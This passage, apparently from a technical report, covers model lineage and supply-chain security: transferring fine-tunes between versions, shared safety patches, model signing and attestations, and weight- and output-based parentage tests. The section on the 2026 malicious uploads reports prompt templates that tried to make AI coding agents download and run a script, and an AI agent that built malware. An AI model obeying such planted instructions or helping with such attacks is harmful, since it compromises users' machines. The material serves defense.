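| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

The transfer turned a base model into one that follows instructions well, without any training. But in math and general knowledge, the result is much closer to the old Instruct model than to the new one. The two base models had similar scores, so most of the improvement in Llama 3.1 Instruct probably came from Meta's new fine-tuning, which the transfer leaves out. If developer A puts its safety fix into an Instruct model, B's developer has to add the difference to that Instruct model rather than to the base model.

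Lin and colleagues also tried this, fine-tuning Llama 3.0 Instruct on each of three languages and adding the resulting changes in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a knowledge test in Turkish, the 3.1 model's score rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same as the fine-tuned 3.0 model's. In Malagasy, it rose from 27.6% to 32.3%. In Sinhala, it fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because the new release was already better than the old fine-tune.

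To find out when transfer fails, the researchers treated five training snapshots of Ai2's OLMo 2 7B as separate versions and fine-tuned each on the same math data. The final snapshot scored 65.5% on grade-school math before fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the previous snapshot raised its score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the changes from a much earlier snapshot instead cut the score to 17.3%. Further fine-tuning then raised it to 78.7%, but that requires the training data again.

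Transfer worked best when the two versions were close enough that mixtures of their weights also performed well. It is therefore more promising for a small safety fix, which probably leaves most of A's weights near their old values, than for a largely retrained "version 2". The main tests measured ability, so they don't show whether a safety fix in the new base would survive the transfer.

### When the weights do not line up

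If developer A trained version 2 from a new random start, its hidden units may be in a different order, so adding the old difference position by position could change the wrong units.

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, May 2025) describes a method that requires no training data and starts by matching the parts of the two models. It pairs attention heads, the components that relate different parts of the input to each other, using a measure that ignores the order of units within each head. It then matches the units inside each pair, rearranges the difference to fit and adds it to the new model.

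The researchers tested the method on two versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. The versions had the same architecture but different training data. The table shows the new version's accuracy in percent and how much each method changed it in percentage points.

| Image task | New version alone | Plain addition | Addition after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.0 | −7.6 | +5.0 |
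| Textures | 47.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4 | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| House numbers | 46.0 | −22.0 | +3.6 |

Matching avoided the damage from plain addition but recovered only a small part of the original fine-tuning. The old fine-tuned models all scored above 95% on their tasks except the textures model, which scored 75%. Rinaldi and colleagues attribute matching's poor result on textures to that weaker starting model. They also got modest gains on four text classification tasks but did not test chat models.

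### Moving an adapter to a new base

An adapter already stores the difference from the base model in a separate file, so a developer can load it on the new base if the architecture hasn't changed. Companies that run many adapters have a strong reason to try this instead of retraining. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ReLoRA* that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take about 8,000 GPU hours for every update of the base. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on four kinds of text, an old adapter did worse on every updated model than it had on the original, but each updated model still did better with it than with no adapter.

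In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied adapters that learn one person's habits on a phone, such as how they tag films. They copied 19 users' adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and the updated models got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. The adapters could not load on Qwen3.5-4B, which has fewer layers, different layer types and a larger vocabulary.

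For that case, the researchers ran the old personalized model on the user's stored film descriptions and trained a new adapter to reproduce its answers. This kept accuracy at its earlier level without the user's original tags. On one phone, it took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. B's developer could use the same approach, but when the goal is to remove a flaw, the new adapter may learn that flaw from the old model if any of the training prompts trigger it.

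### One patch for a whole family

Developer A could also publish a patch that others attach to their models. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train a sequence of 50 artificial tokens that goes in front of every prompt and makes a flawed model answer more like a safer one. For Llama 2 7B, this adds 0.003% to the number of weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The patches reduced toxic language, gender bias and harmful answers in several models. In the main experiments, though, the researchers trained a separate patch for each model, so the results don't show that a patch for A's model would work on B's.

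Han and Takahashi tested that kind of reuse in *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026). Their method runs a safety-trained base model on harmful and harmless prompts, measures the average difference in its activations, and uses that difference to build a small adapter that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. For the smaller models, extracting the difference took one or two minutes on a single GPU. Anyone can then attach the same adapter, without further training, to other models derived from that base, and remove it if it causes problems.

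The researchers first measured how far public fine-tunes fell below their official, safety-trained base. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and general ability. The eight models in the Llama 3.2 1B family averaged 4.2 points below the base across the four scores. The four Qwen3 1.7B fine-tunes averaged 7.7 points below, mainly because they refused far more harmless requests, though they were slightly better than their base at refusing harmful ones.

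These figures do not estimate how much a typical fine-tune deteriorates, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and included some that people had made unsafe on purpose. One of the eight Llama models is the earlier model from which Meta made the official base, not a fine-tune of that base. Excluding it reduces the average shortfall from 4.2 to about 2.6 points.

The researchers then attached one shared patch per family. The table shows the average shortfall before the patch and how many points the patch added or removed.

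| Family | Shortfall before patch | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyberattack help | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 7.7 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.6 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

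In the two small families, the patch recovered 55% and 36% of the average shortfall. After patching, the Llama models refused harmful requests more reliably than their official base. But every family also became less willing to answer harmless requests, and in the largest family the side effects outweighed the gains. General ability didn't change in the smallest Llama models, but that isn't very reassuring because their official base scored only 16.9 out of 100.

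Averages also hide models that got worse. The patch lowered the overall scores of three of the eight Llama models by 1.1 to 2.0 points. For one of them, building the patch with different harmless prompts turned a 1.8-point loss into a 0.5-point gain, so some side effects may be avoidable.

On the same eight models, an existing method called RESTA achieved the same average gain of 2.3 points. Its improvement in refusing harmful requests was smaller, at 5.9 points, but it made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless ones. Another method, SafetyLock, lowered the average by 2.4 points because the models refused many more harmless requests.

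The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Three AI models judged the answers, but all three agreed on only 22% of them, and scoring with just one of them could turn a safety gain into a loss. The test prompts differed from those used to build the patch but came from the same benchmarks. Han and Takahashi did not test attackers who adapt to the patch. They also gave every model the same standard safety instructions and prompt format, so the patch might work differently with a model's own template.

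This last limit matters for A's flaw, which appears only with an odd prompt format, so a patch that generally strengthens refusals might not help. To choose a patch, the app's developer also has to know which family D belongs to. Han and Takahashi recommend testing a model with and without the patch before any high-risk release. For D, those tests should include the prompts from developer A's announcement and ordinary medical questions that the app still needs to answer.

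## Signatures, attestations and bills of materials

Nearly every step in repairing D depends on knowing exactly which models it came from. A model card is weak evidence of this, because a publisher can write anything in it. Software developers have long used cryptographic signatures and machine-readable component lists to keep better records, and several groups have adapted these tools to models.

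### How a developer signs a model

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one weight out of seven billion changes the string, and cryptographers consider it infeasible to construct a different file that produces the same string. Developer A could publish the hash next to the file, but anyone able to replace the file on the hub could probably replace the hash too. A signature solves this problem because creating one requires a private key, which Developer A keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which Developer A publishes.

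Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for signing all the files of a model together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released it in June 2025. With the public log that some signing services add, the process works like this:

1. A program hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the prompt template.
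2. The program writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. Developer A signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file.
4. The program enters the signature in a public log.
5. A user's software hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and belongs to developer A.

The user has to know whose signature to expect. Anyone can sign a file, so a valid signature from a stranger shows only that the stranger published it.

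Private keys can leak, and many developers dislike looking after them. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., ICML 2025) proposes signing models with Sigstore, a free service for open-source software that avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and a program creates a temporary pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and typically expires after about ten minutes. After signing the model, the developer no longer needs the private key.

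Sigstore's log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't change or remove them undetected. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of a billion, the operator needs to supply only about 30 hashes.

The log does not stop anyone from signing a malicious file, but it makes the signature public. If a thief used developer A's account to sign one, developer A could notice a signature it had never made. Users can also confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, rather than one prepared specially for them.

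Signing a model takes little compute. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B in about one second and the 2.3 terabytes of Llama 3.1 405B in 32 minutes. The rest of the signing process added about half a second.

### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalog, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that it has also built the signing format into Kaggle, Google's model hub, and experimented there with making signing easier for publishers.

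Hugging Face has an older option that lets publishers sign each change to a page with their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two studies that found that publishers used it for fewer than 2% of models. PyPI, the Python package site, also had optional signatures. Few publishers used them, users could not verify many of those that existed, and the site eventually dropped them. Maven Central, a collection of Java packages, requires signatures.

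A hub could sign uploads by default, as Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest, since publishers have to log in anyway. This would probably increase adoption more than another optional feature would. But the signature would depend on the same login as the upload, so someone who stole a publisher's account might be able to sign too. Researchers have already found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, which might make it easier to extend Nvidia's signing practice there.

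Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies running models on servers still have to set up signature checks on downloads by hand, even for Nvidia's signed models. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends checking the signature immediately before the software loads a model. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also advises developers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter the model before publication.

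Some developers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through prompt templates and settings that such a signature doesn't cover. Signing and checking the whole release blocks the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates as something users will edit.

### Linking a derived model to its parents

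A signature on D identifies D's publisher but not its parents. To identify the parents, D's developer needs to publish an attestation, a signed statement about how the file was made. Each attestation includes the hashes of the new model and its parents. CoSAI calls a series of these attestations "signature chaining". Here is how the chain might look for the running example, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

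| Signed by | Hash of the model | Hashes of its parents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 3f9c | None |
| Developer B | 71ab | 3f9c |
| Developer C | e402 | 71ab and 58d6 (the storytelling model) |
| Developer D | 0b7e | e402 |

The app's developer computes the hash of D's file, 0b7e, and finds the statement for it. That statement gives e402, which leads to developer C's statement, then to B and A. Unlike the name in a base model field, 3f9c refers to one exact version of A and stays the same if somebody renames or deletes A's page. If developer A listed 3f9c in its security announcement, a program could follow the chain and warn the app's developer automatically, providing the matching step that model users currently lack.

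Now suppose developer C publishes no attestation. D's statement still contains e402, but nothing connects e402 to 71ab. The statements for A and B remain valid, but the app's developer cannot tell that they are relevant.

If each of the four developers independently has a 90% chance of publishing a statement, the chance that the whole chain is complete is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Documenting the storytelling model as well requires a fifth statement, which lowers the chance to 59%. If each developer's chance is 50%, about 6% of four-statement chains would be complete. Omissions probably cluster in practice, as they do on model cards, so some model families would have complete records and others almost none. CoSAI recommends that verification software keep whatever parts of the record it can confirm when an upstream developer has signed nothing.

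A server can load a base model and an adapter separately and combine them in memory, so both files may have valid signatures even though nobody has signed the combined model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists this kind of assembly and the number of organizations that may contribute to one model among the reasons ordinary software signing fits models poorly.

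A complete chain can also be false. Developer B could fine-tune a different model but put A's hash in its attestation, and the signature would still be valid. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide which signers to trust and stop trusting those who make false statements. This gives a large company a good reason to be honest, but does little to deter somebody who can open a new account in minutes.

### Checking a quantization by repeating it

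The app's developer may be able to check the last step, from C to D, without trusting D's publisher. Quantization involves no training, so a second person can quantize C and compare the hash of the result with D's. If the hashes match, D is what its publisher claims. Software projects do this routinely, and independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux system.

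In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether GGUF repositories provide enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization exactly. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no weights. None of the remaining 198 provided enough information. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but no file or model card recorded the full software setup, including the compiler and its settings.

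The count is zero partly because GGUF has no field for this information. Some files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four Qwen repositories by one careful publisher, who had released the 16-bit weights and named the version of the quantization program. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. After adding two missing details, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Apple one.

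One missing detail was the precision of each part of the model. The publisher had stored some parts at higher precision than the four bits suggested by a label like "Q4_K_M". The other was how the program rounds when it computes a × b + c. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and a, b and c are 1.05, 1.19 and 10.0. If it rounds after each operation, it gets 1.25, then 11.25, which rounds to 11.3. If it combines the two operations and rounds only at the end, it gets 11.2495, which rounds to 11.2. Tiny differences like this can change the scale factor for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. Turning off the combined operation made the outputs match across the two types of processor for the main four-bit format, with almost no effect on quality in the one model tested.

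Some quantization programs first run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to measure which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai repeated this with the same text, their measurements differed very slightly from the published ones, but quantizing with them changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays. A publisher therefore has to release the measurements themselves and record their hash. None of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires publishers to tie these measurements to the quantized model.

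If publishers recorded these details, users would no longer have to trust the person who quantized a model, but they would still have to trust the original model. An exact match shows that D was faithfully quantized from C, so any backdoor in C would carry over to D.

### What a bill of materials records

The company that makes the app may have dozens of other products. When developer A announces a flaw in its model, the company wants to know which of those products contain the model. A bill of materials is meant to show this.

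The two main formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list the packages in a piece of software. SPDX 3.0 added profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for a model's type, training, known limitations and test results. It can also record how items are related, such as which dataset a model was trained on or which model it descends from. CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component. The entry can include a hash, the model's ancestors, and a structured model card with its architecture, datasets and intended uses.

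If every product has a complete bill of materials, the company's software can combine the bills into one graph, start at A's hash and follow the links downstream to B, C and D, then the app, listing every other product it finds. The search could take seconds. Developers can also sign a bill of materials to show who compiled it and that nobody has changed it since.

The search result depends on what people have recorded. If a program fills in the app's bill of materials from the model card fields on Hugging Face, it stops at C, because C's base model field is empty. A search for A then finds nothing, just as it would if the app didn't contain A.

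Both formats can mark part of a list as incomplete or unknown. A well-designed program would mark C's parent as unknown instead of treating the empty field as proof that C has no parent. The company could then sort its products into those that contain A, those that do not, and those that need testing. It would probably have to test many of them, because the field is often empty.

Use of these formats for models appears to be low, though nobody seems to have measured it directly. Ajibode and colleagues write that bills of materials for AI have not reached large-scale adoption, lack tools, and are hard to produce because the necessary data is missing. In their survey, 13.6% of producers and 14.3% of consumers used a tool to trace lineage. Both groups, when they suspected a flaw in an upstream model, relied more on testing their own models than on systematically working out which ones were affected.

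### The malicious uploads of autumn 2026

Several attacks on Hugging Face users in 2026 provide a practical test of these tools. In May, attackers uploaded a fake version of a new OpenAI model, with the real model's description copied word for word. The fake stole data from Windows computers and reached the hub's trending list (The Hacker News, 2026).

A larger campaign began in September. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts posing as small Qwen2 models, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). Users had downloaded them more than 32,000 times. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model, only a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server if the user allowed the repository's code to run. Hugging Face's scanners missed it because they looked for known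 malware and unsafe file formats. After Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

On 24 November, someone used an AI agent to publish a fake fine-tune of Llama that stole passwords and keys. The agent tested the malware on its own machine and leaked its own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and there were no known victims, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

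*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. Two of the repositories contained a hidden Windows program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The other three had prompt templates that tried to make AI coding agents download and run a script.

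Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000, but this rate is a poor estimate of the overall risk. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so the rate for that format is about one in 45,000. The count excludes other kinds of unsafe files, such as the nearly 17,000 models in the database that Nguyen and colleagues used. A search for hidden programs and altered templates would also miss a backdoor in the weights.

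Requiring a signature from a publisher on an approved list would have stopped all of these attacks, but accepting any valid signature would have stopped none, because the attackers could have signed their own uploads. Checking for an approved publisher would have been easy for someone who wanted OpenAI's or Alibaba's own model, provided those companies signed their releases. But unfamiliar accounts openly offered the five GGUF models as modified versions, and an approved list strict enough to exclude them would also exclude most of the derived models on the hub, including harmless ones like B, C and D.

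Chained attestations would have helped less, because the publisher of the fake Llama could have signed a statement that included the real Llama's hash. Someone would have had to compare the files to disprove it.

The GGUF attack also exposes a gap in rebuilding as a check. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights in their trial and took the template from the published file. Such a check could have passed a file with genuine weights but a malicious template and a hidden program. Comparing the entire file with a clean rebuild would have revealed the difference, but only if the template used in the rebuild came from a trusted source.

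Requesting a fixed, earlier version of the models would have given users partial protection. The attacker uploaded the two models with the hidden Windows program on 22 and 24 November, then changed their templates on 26 November so that the models would ask users to start it. Copies downloaded before that change contained the program but not the request, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains.

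Hashes were most useful after the discovery. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, the German site KIberblick identified a copy of one malicious file on Ollama, another download site, without downloading it. The file's published hash exactly matched the one listed on Ollama (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). The Ollama page showed 173 downloads. A company with hashes in its bills of materials could search its own products in the same way, but would miss any copy that the attacker had changed even slightly.

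Signatures are best at stopping an attacker from replacing a legitimate publisher's files. None of the reports describes such an attack, but it remains a realistic danger because AI agents hacked Hugging Face itself earlier in 2026, as Stokel-Walker notes. An intruder who could change any file on the hub still could not produce Alibaba's signature without access to Alibaba's keys or accounts.

### Recording the training run itself

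An attestation that model B was fine-tuned from model A is still only a claim by B's developer. Repeating the fine-tuning would be a much weaker check than repeating a quantization. The repeat takes about as much compute as the original fine-tuning, and small differences in how GPUs order their calculations usually prevent an exact match.

Some proposals use trusted hardware instead. A processor runs the training program in a protected area and signs a statement containing the hashes of the program, A, the medical texts and B. Developer B could not name a different parent without defeating the hardware's protection. Atlas, a research system mentioned in the Kubernetes study, combines trusted hardware with public logs to cover a model's whole life cycle.

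A developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the private data used in it. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that researchers had built such proofs for simple statistical models and some neural networks, but that no one had shown they could work for large models with reasonable proof sizes and computing times.

Their own proposal covers the training data. The developer arranges hashes of all the training examples in a tree and publishes the hash at the top. If researchers later discover a poisoned document, the developer can prove whether its hash is in the tree without revealing any other example. In tests, building the tree for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and producing or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. But an altered copy of the document would have a different hash, so a proof that the original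 is absent would not rule out a near-duplicate.

The tree also doesn't show that the developer trained on the listed data. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest combining the tree with trusted hardware or a proof of the training run. Even then, users would know only which files went into B and which program processed them. If the medical texts contained examples that planted a backdoor, the hardware would accurately record the training without revealing the backdoor.

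## Inferring a model's parents from its weights and outputs

Developers may not create signatures or attestations that identify a model's parents, and they can sign false statements. But D's weights still came partly from A's, and statistical tests can often detect such a link without any documents.

### Why derivation leaves a trace

Two developers who start training from different random weights end up with unrelated numbers in the same positions, even if they use the same architecture and training data. A common way to measure this is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights u and v,

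cos(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / √(Σuᵢ² × Σvᵢ²).

The result is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For two random lists of n numbers, it typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, so chance alone would produce a similarity of around 0.0002.

A derived model's weights usually differ only slightly from its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, measured a similarity of 0.9998 between Llama 2 7B and Nous-Hermes, a community fine-tune. A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. So the quantization that produced D probably did little to hide its origins. The merge that produced C is a bigger obstacle, because only part of C comes from B.

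### Comparing a model with reordered copies

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would score. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to turn it into a probability. Their method compares B with copies of A whose hidden units are in a different order, which leaves A's outputs unchanged. If A and B are unrelated, the order of A's units has nothing to do with the order of B's, so a reordered copy of A should be about as similar to B as A itself is. The test works like this:

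1. Measure the similarity between A and B, comparing weights in the same positions.
2. Make 99 copies of A, each with its hidden units in a random order, and measure the similarity between each copy and B.
3. Rank the result for the original A among all 100 results.

If the models are unrelated, every rank is equally likely, so the original has a 1% chance of coming first. If it does come first, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme when the models are unrelated) is 0.01. This value is exact as long as A's training treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. It is exact no matter how B's publisher trained B, so developer A can use the test without trusting that publisher.

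With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster test that needs no copies. It pairs the hidden units of the two models so that the paired units are as similar as possible, then checks whether they occupy the same positions. If there are h units, and dᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its partner, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)).

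If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, r is 1. For unrelated models, r should be near 0, and a standard formula gives the probability that such models would produce a higher r than the one observed. The test repeats this for each layer and combines the results into one p-value.

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs, and the faster test's p-values were often too small for the software to store. One of the related models was Llemma, a version of Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. Measuring how much two models' outputs differed was less reliable. CodeLlama's next-token probabilities differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than those of two independently trained models differed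 from each other.

The exact test fails if somebody reorders B's hidden units after fine-tuning, because it compares units in the same positions. A more robust version examines layers where each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, which have to move together when the unit moves. It pairs the two models' units once using each set, then checks whether the two pairings agree. They should agree for related models whatever order the units are in, but only by chance for unrelated models.

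The robust test also works on models with different architectures and can compare individual layers. It identified the layers that Meta had probably reused from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Nobody has proved that its results are exact p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs they were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages. One result was 0.027, which would count as a match at the usual threshold of 0.05. Related models scored so close to zero that a much stricter threshold would still detect them.

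### Telling descendants from distilled models

A model distilled from another may answer much as the original does without containing any of its weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested whether weights alone are enough to distinguish a distilled model from a fine-tuned one.

The method applies to models built from blocks that each add a correction to their input, as most language models are. In a simple block, the matrix W_in turns the input into hidden units, and W_out turns the hidden units into the correction. The method multiplies the two matrices to get M = W_out × W_in. Each hidden unit adds one term to this product, so reordering the units doesn't change M.

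Training tends to give M a strong diagonal in all such models, related or not. The method removes this shared pattern by calculating

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the width of the matrix, and I is the identity matrix. If M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −5), the average diagonal entry is −4, so R has the rows (1, 1) and (0, −1). The final score is the average cosine similarity between the R matrices of corresponding blocks. The method calls two models related if they score higher than the reference model does with any of a set of independently trained models.

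In tests on small language models with about 30 million weights, quantized, fine-tuned and adapter-trained descendants had average scores of at least 0.98. The lowest-scoring descendant, a model with 70% of its weights removed, scored 0.855. Distilled models averaged 0.002 and independently trained models 0.003, and the method separated both groups from the descendants perfectly.

The researchers then compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models. Two ordinary fine-tunes scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models scored far lower, all below 0.00005 according to the paper's text, though its table lists one at 0.0004. The formal evidence is weaker than this gap suggests, because the smallest possible p-value with n independent models for comparison is 1/(n + 1), or 12.5% with seven.

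### Comparing outputs

If a company offers a model only as a hosted service, outsiders have to rely on its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. It sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent, and several control models, which have similar abilities but are not ancestors of the suspect. The prompts avoid obvious continuations. The test then counts how often each of the other models produces the same next token as the suspect.

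Suppose D agrees with A on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. The difference is 0.08, with a standard error of

√(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022.

The difference is therefore about 3.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The test identifies A as the parent only if D agrees with A significantly more than with every control, after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

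Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on two collections of Hugging Face models. Precision is the share of the test's predicted parents that are correct, and recall is the share of real parent–child links that the test finds.

| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall, 1–4 billion weights | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
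| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

At 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. More prompts help the test find weak links but also make it sensitive to similarities unrelated to parentage. With 500 prompts chosen to be more informative, the test was about as accurate as with 3,000 random ones.

Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four chosen at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the more varied collection of smaller ones. Two medical models can agree often just because they do similar work, so a test of B should include other medical models as controls.

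Similar training data can also make unrelated models look related. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models on 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked highest near the end of its computation. It scored the similarity of two models' lists by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

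| Relationship between the models | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 |
| Fine-tune and its documented base model | 0.39 |
| Same model family, different size | 0.38 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

The first two averages come from only three pairs each, but they show why high overlap does not prove descent. Wu and colleagues found that shared data had the same effect in models from different organizations.

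They also tried to identify the base models of five DeepSeek-R1 distillations. DeepSeek made these by training existing Qwen and Llama models on outputs from its R1 model, so each has both a base model and a teacher. Out of 33 candidates, the correct base ranked first once and second four times. For one model, the closest match was another R1 distillation made from a different Qwen base. For another, it was a newer Qwen model that did not exist when DeepSeek made the distillation. Output comparisons like this help narrow down the candidates, but a developer would need other evidence to choose between close relatives.

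### Getting a verdict from a partial download

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA for people who want to check a model without downloading all of it. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. This takes around two minutes and requires no GPU. The tool selects which weights to read based on the layer and the role of each matrix, so it samples the same positions in any two models with matching shapes.

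It then compares four kinds of evidence with stored data on 37 base models: the sampled weights, the spread of the weights in each layer, the small vectors that rescale activations, and the singular values of some matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, and they don't change if somebody reorders the hidden units. A statistical model combines the evidence into a probability. If the tool can't calculate one kind of evidence, it uses the average value from unrelated models instead, so missing data counts as neither a match nor a mismatch.

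The tool returns one of eight verdicts: exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, same lineage, likely merge, same family but unresolved, no match, or insufficient evidence. It reports a positive match only at a probability of at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these limits because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed link.

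The paper tested modelDNA on real models whose developers had documented their parents. For all 13 models in the scored set, the correct base ranked first out of eight candidates, with a probability of at least 0.94. None of the 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90. The highest-scoring unrelated pair, at 0.66, falls in the inconclusive range, although the paper describes that range as empty in this test. Even if the pairs were fully independent, which they aren't, finding no false matches in 107 pairs would be compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 2.8%.

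The tool can read GGUF files, so the app's developer could use it on D. But rounding the weights to four bits changes them about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool may identify the parent without being able to tell a quantized copy from a fine-tune. Merged models can also be hard to classify. The tool's verdict on AlphaMonarch-7B, which came from a chain of merges within the Mistral family, was "same family but unresolved". C could get the same verdict if the storytelling model also descends from A.

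### Recovering the proportions of a merge

Carrying A's fix over to C without repeating the merge requires knowing λ, B's share of the mix. If C's developer never published it, the weights may still reveal it. Suppose a certain weight is 2 in B, 6 in the storytelling model and 3 in C. Then

2λ + 6(1 − λ) = 3,

so λ = 0.75, and the mix is 75% B and 25% storytelling model. If the merge used the same proportions throughout, a position with weights of 1.0 and 1.4 in the parents should have 1.1 in C. Agreement across many positions is good evidence that these proportions are correct.

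Rounding and more complicated merging methods introduce small errors, so modelDNA finds the proportions that best fit hundreds of thousands of sampled weights. It requires the proportions to add up to 1, which allows it to subtract one parent from everything else, giving (3 − 2) = 0.25 × (6 − 2) in the example. Merged models usually have parents with a common base, so the parents' weights are almost the same and hard to separate. Subtracting the base leaves only the changes from fine-tuning, which tend to differ much more.

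Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B combines three models in the proportions 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. NeuralPipe-7B mixes two parents in proportions that vary by layer, and the estimates for its attention layers followed the published curve almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.999.

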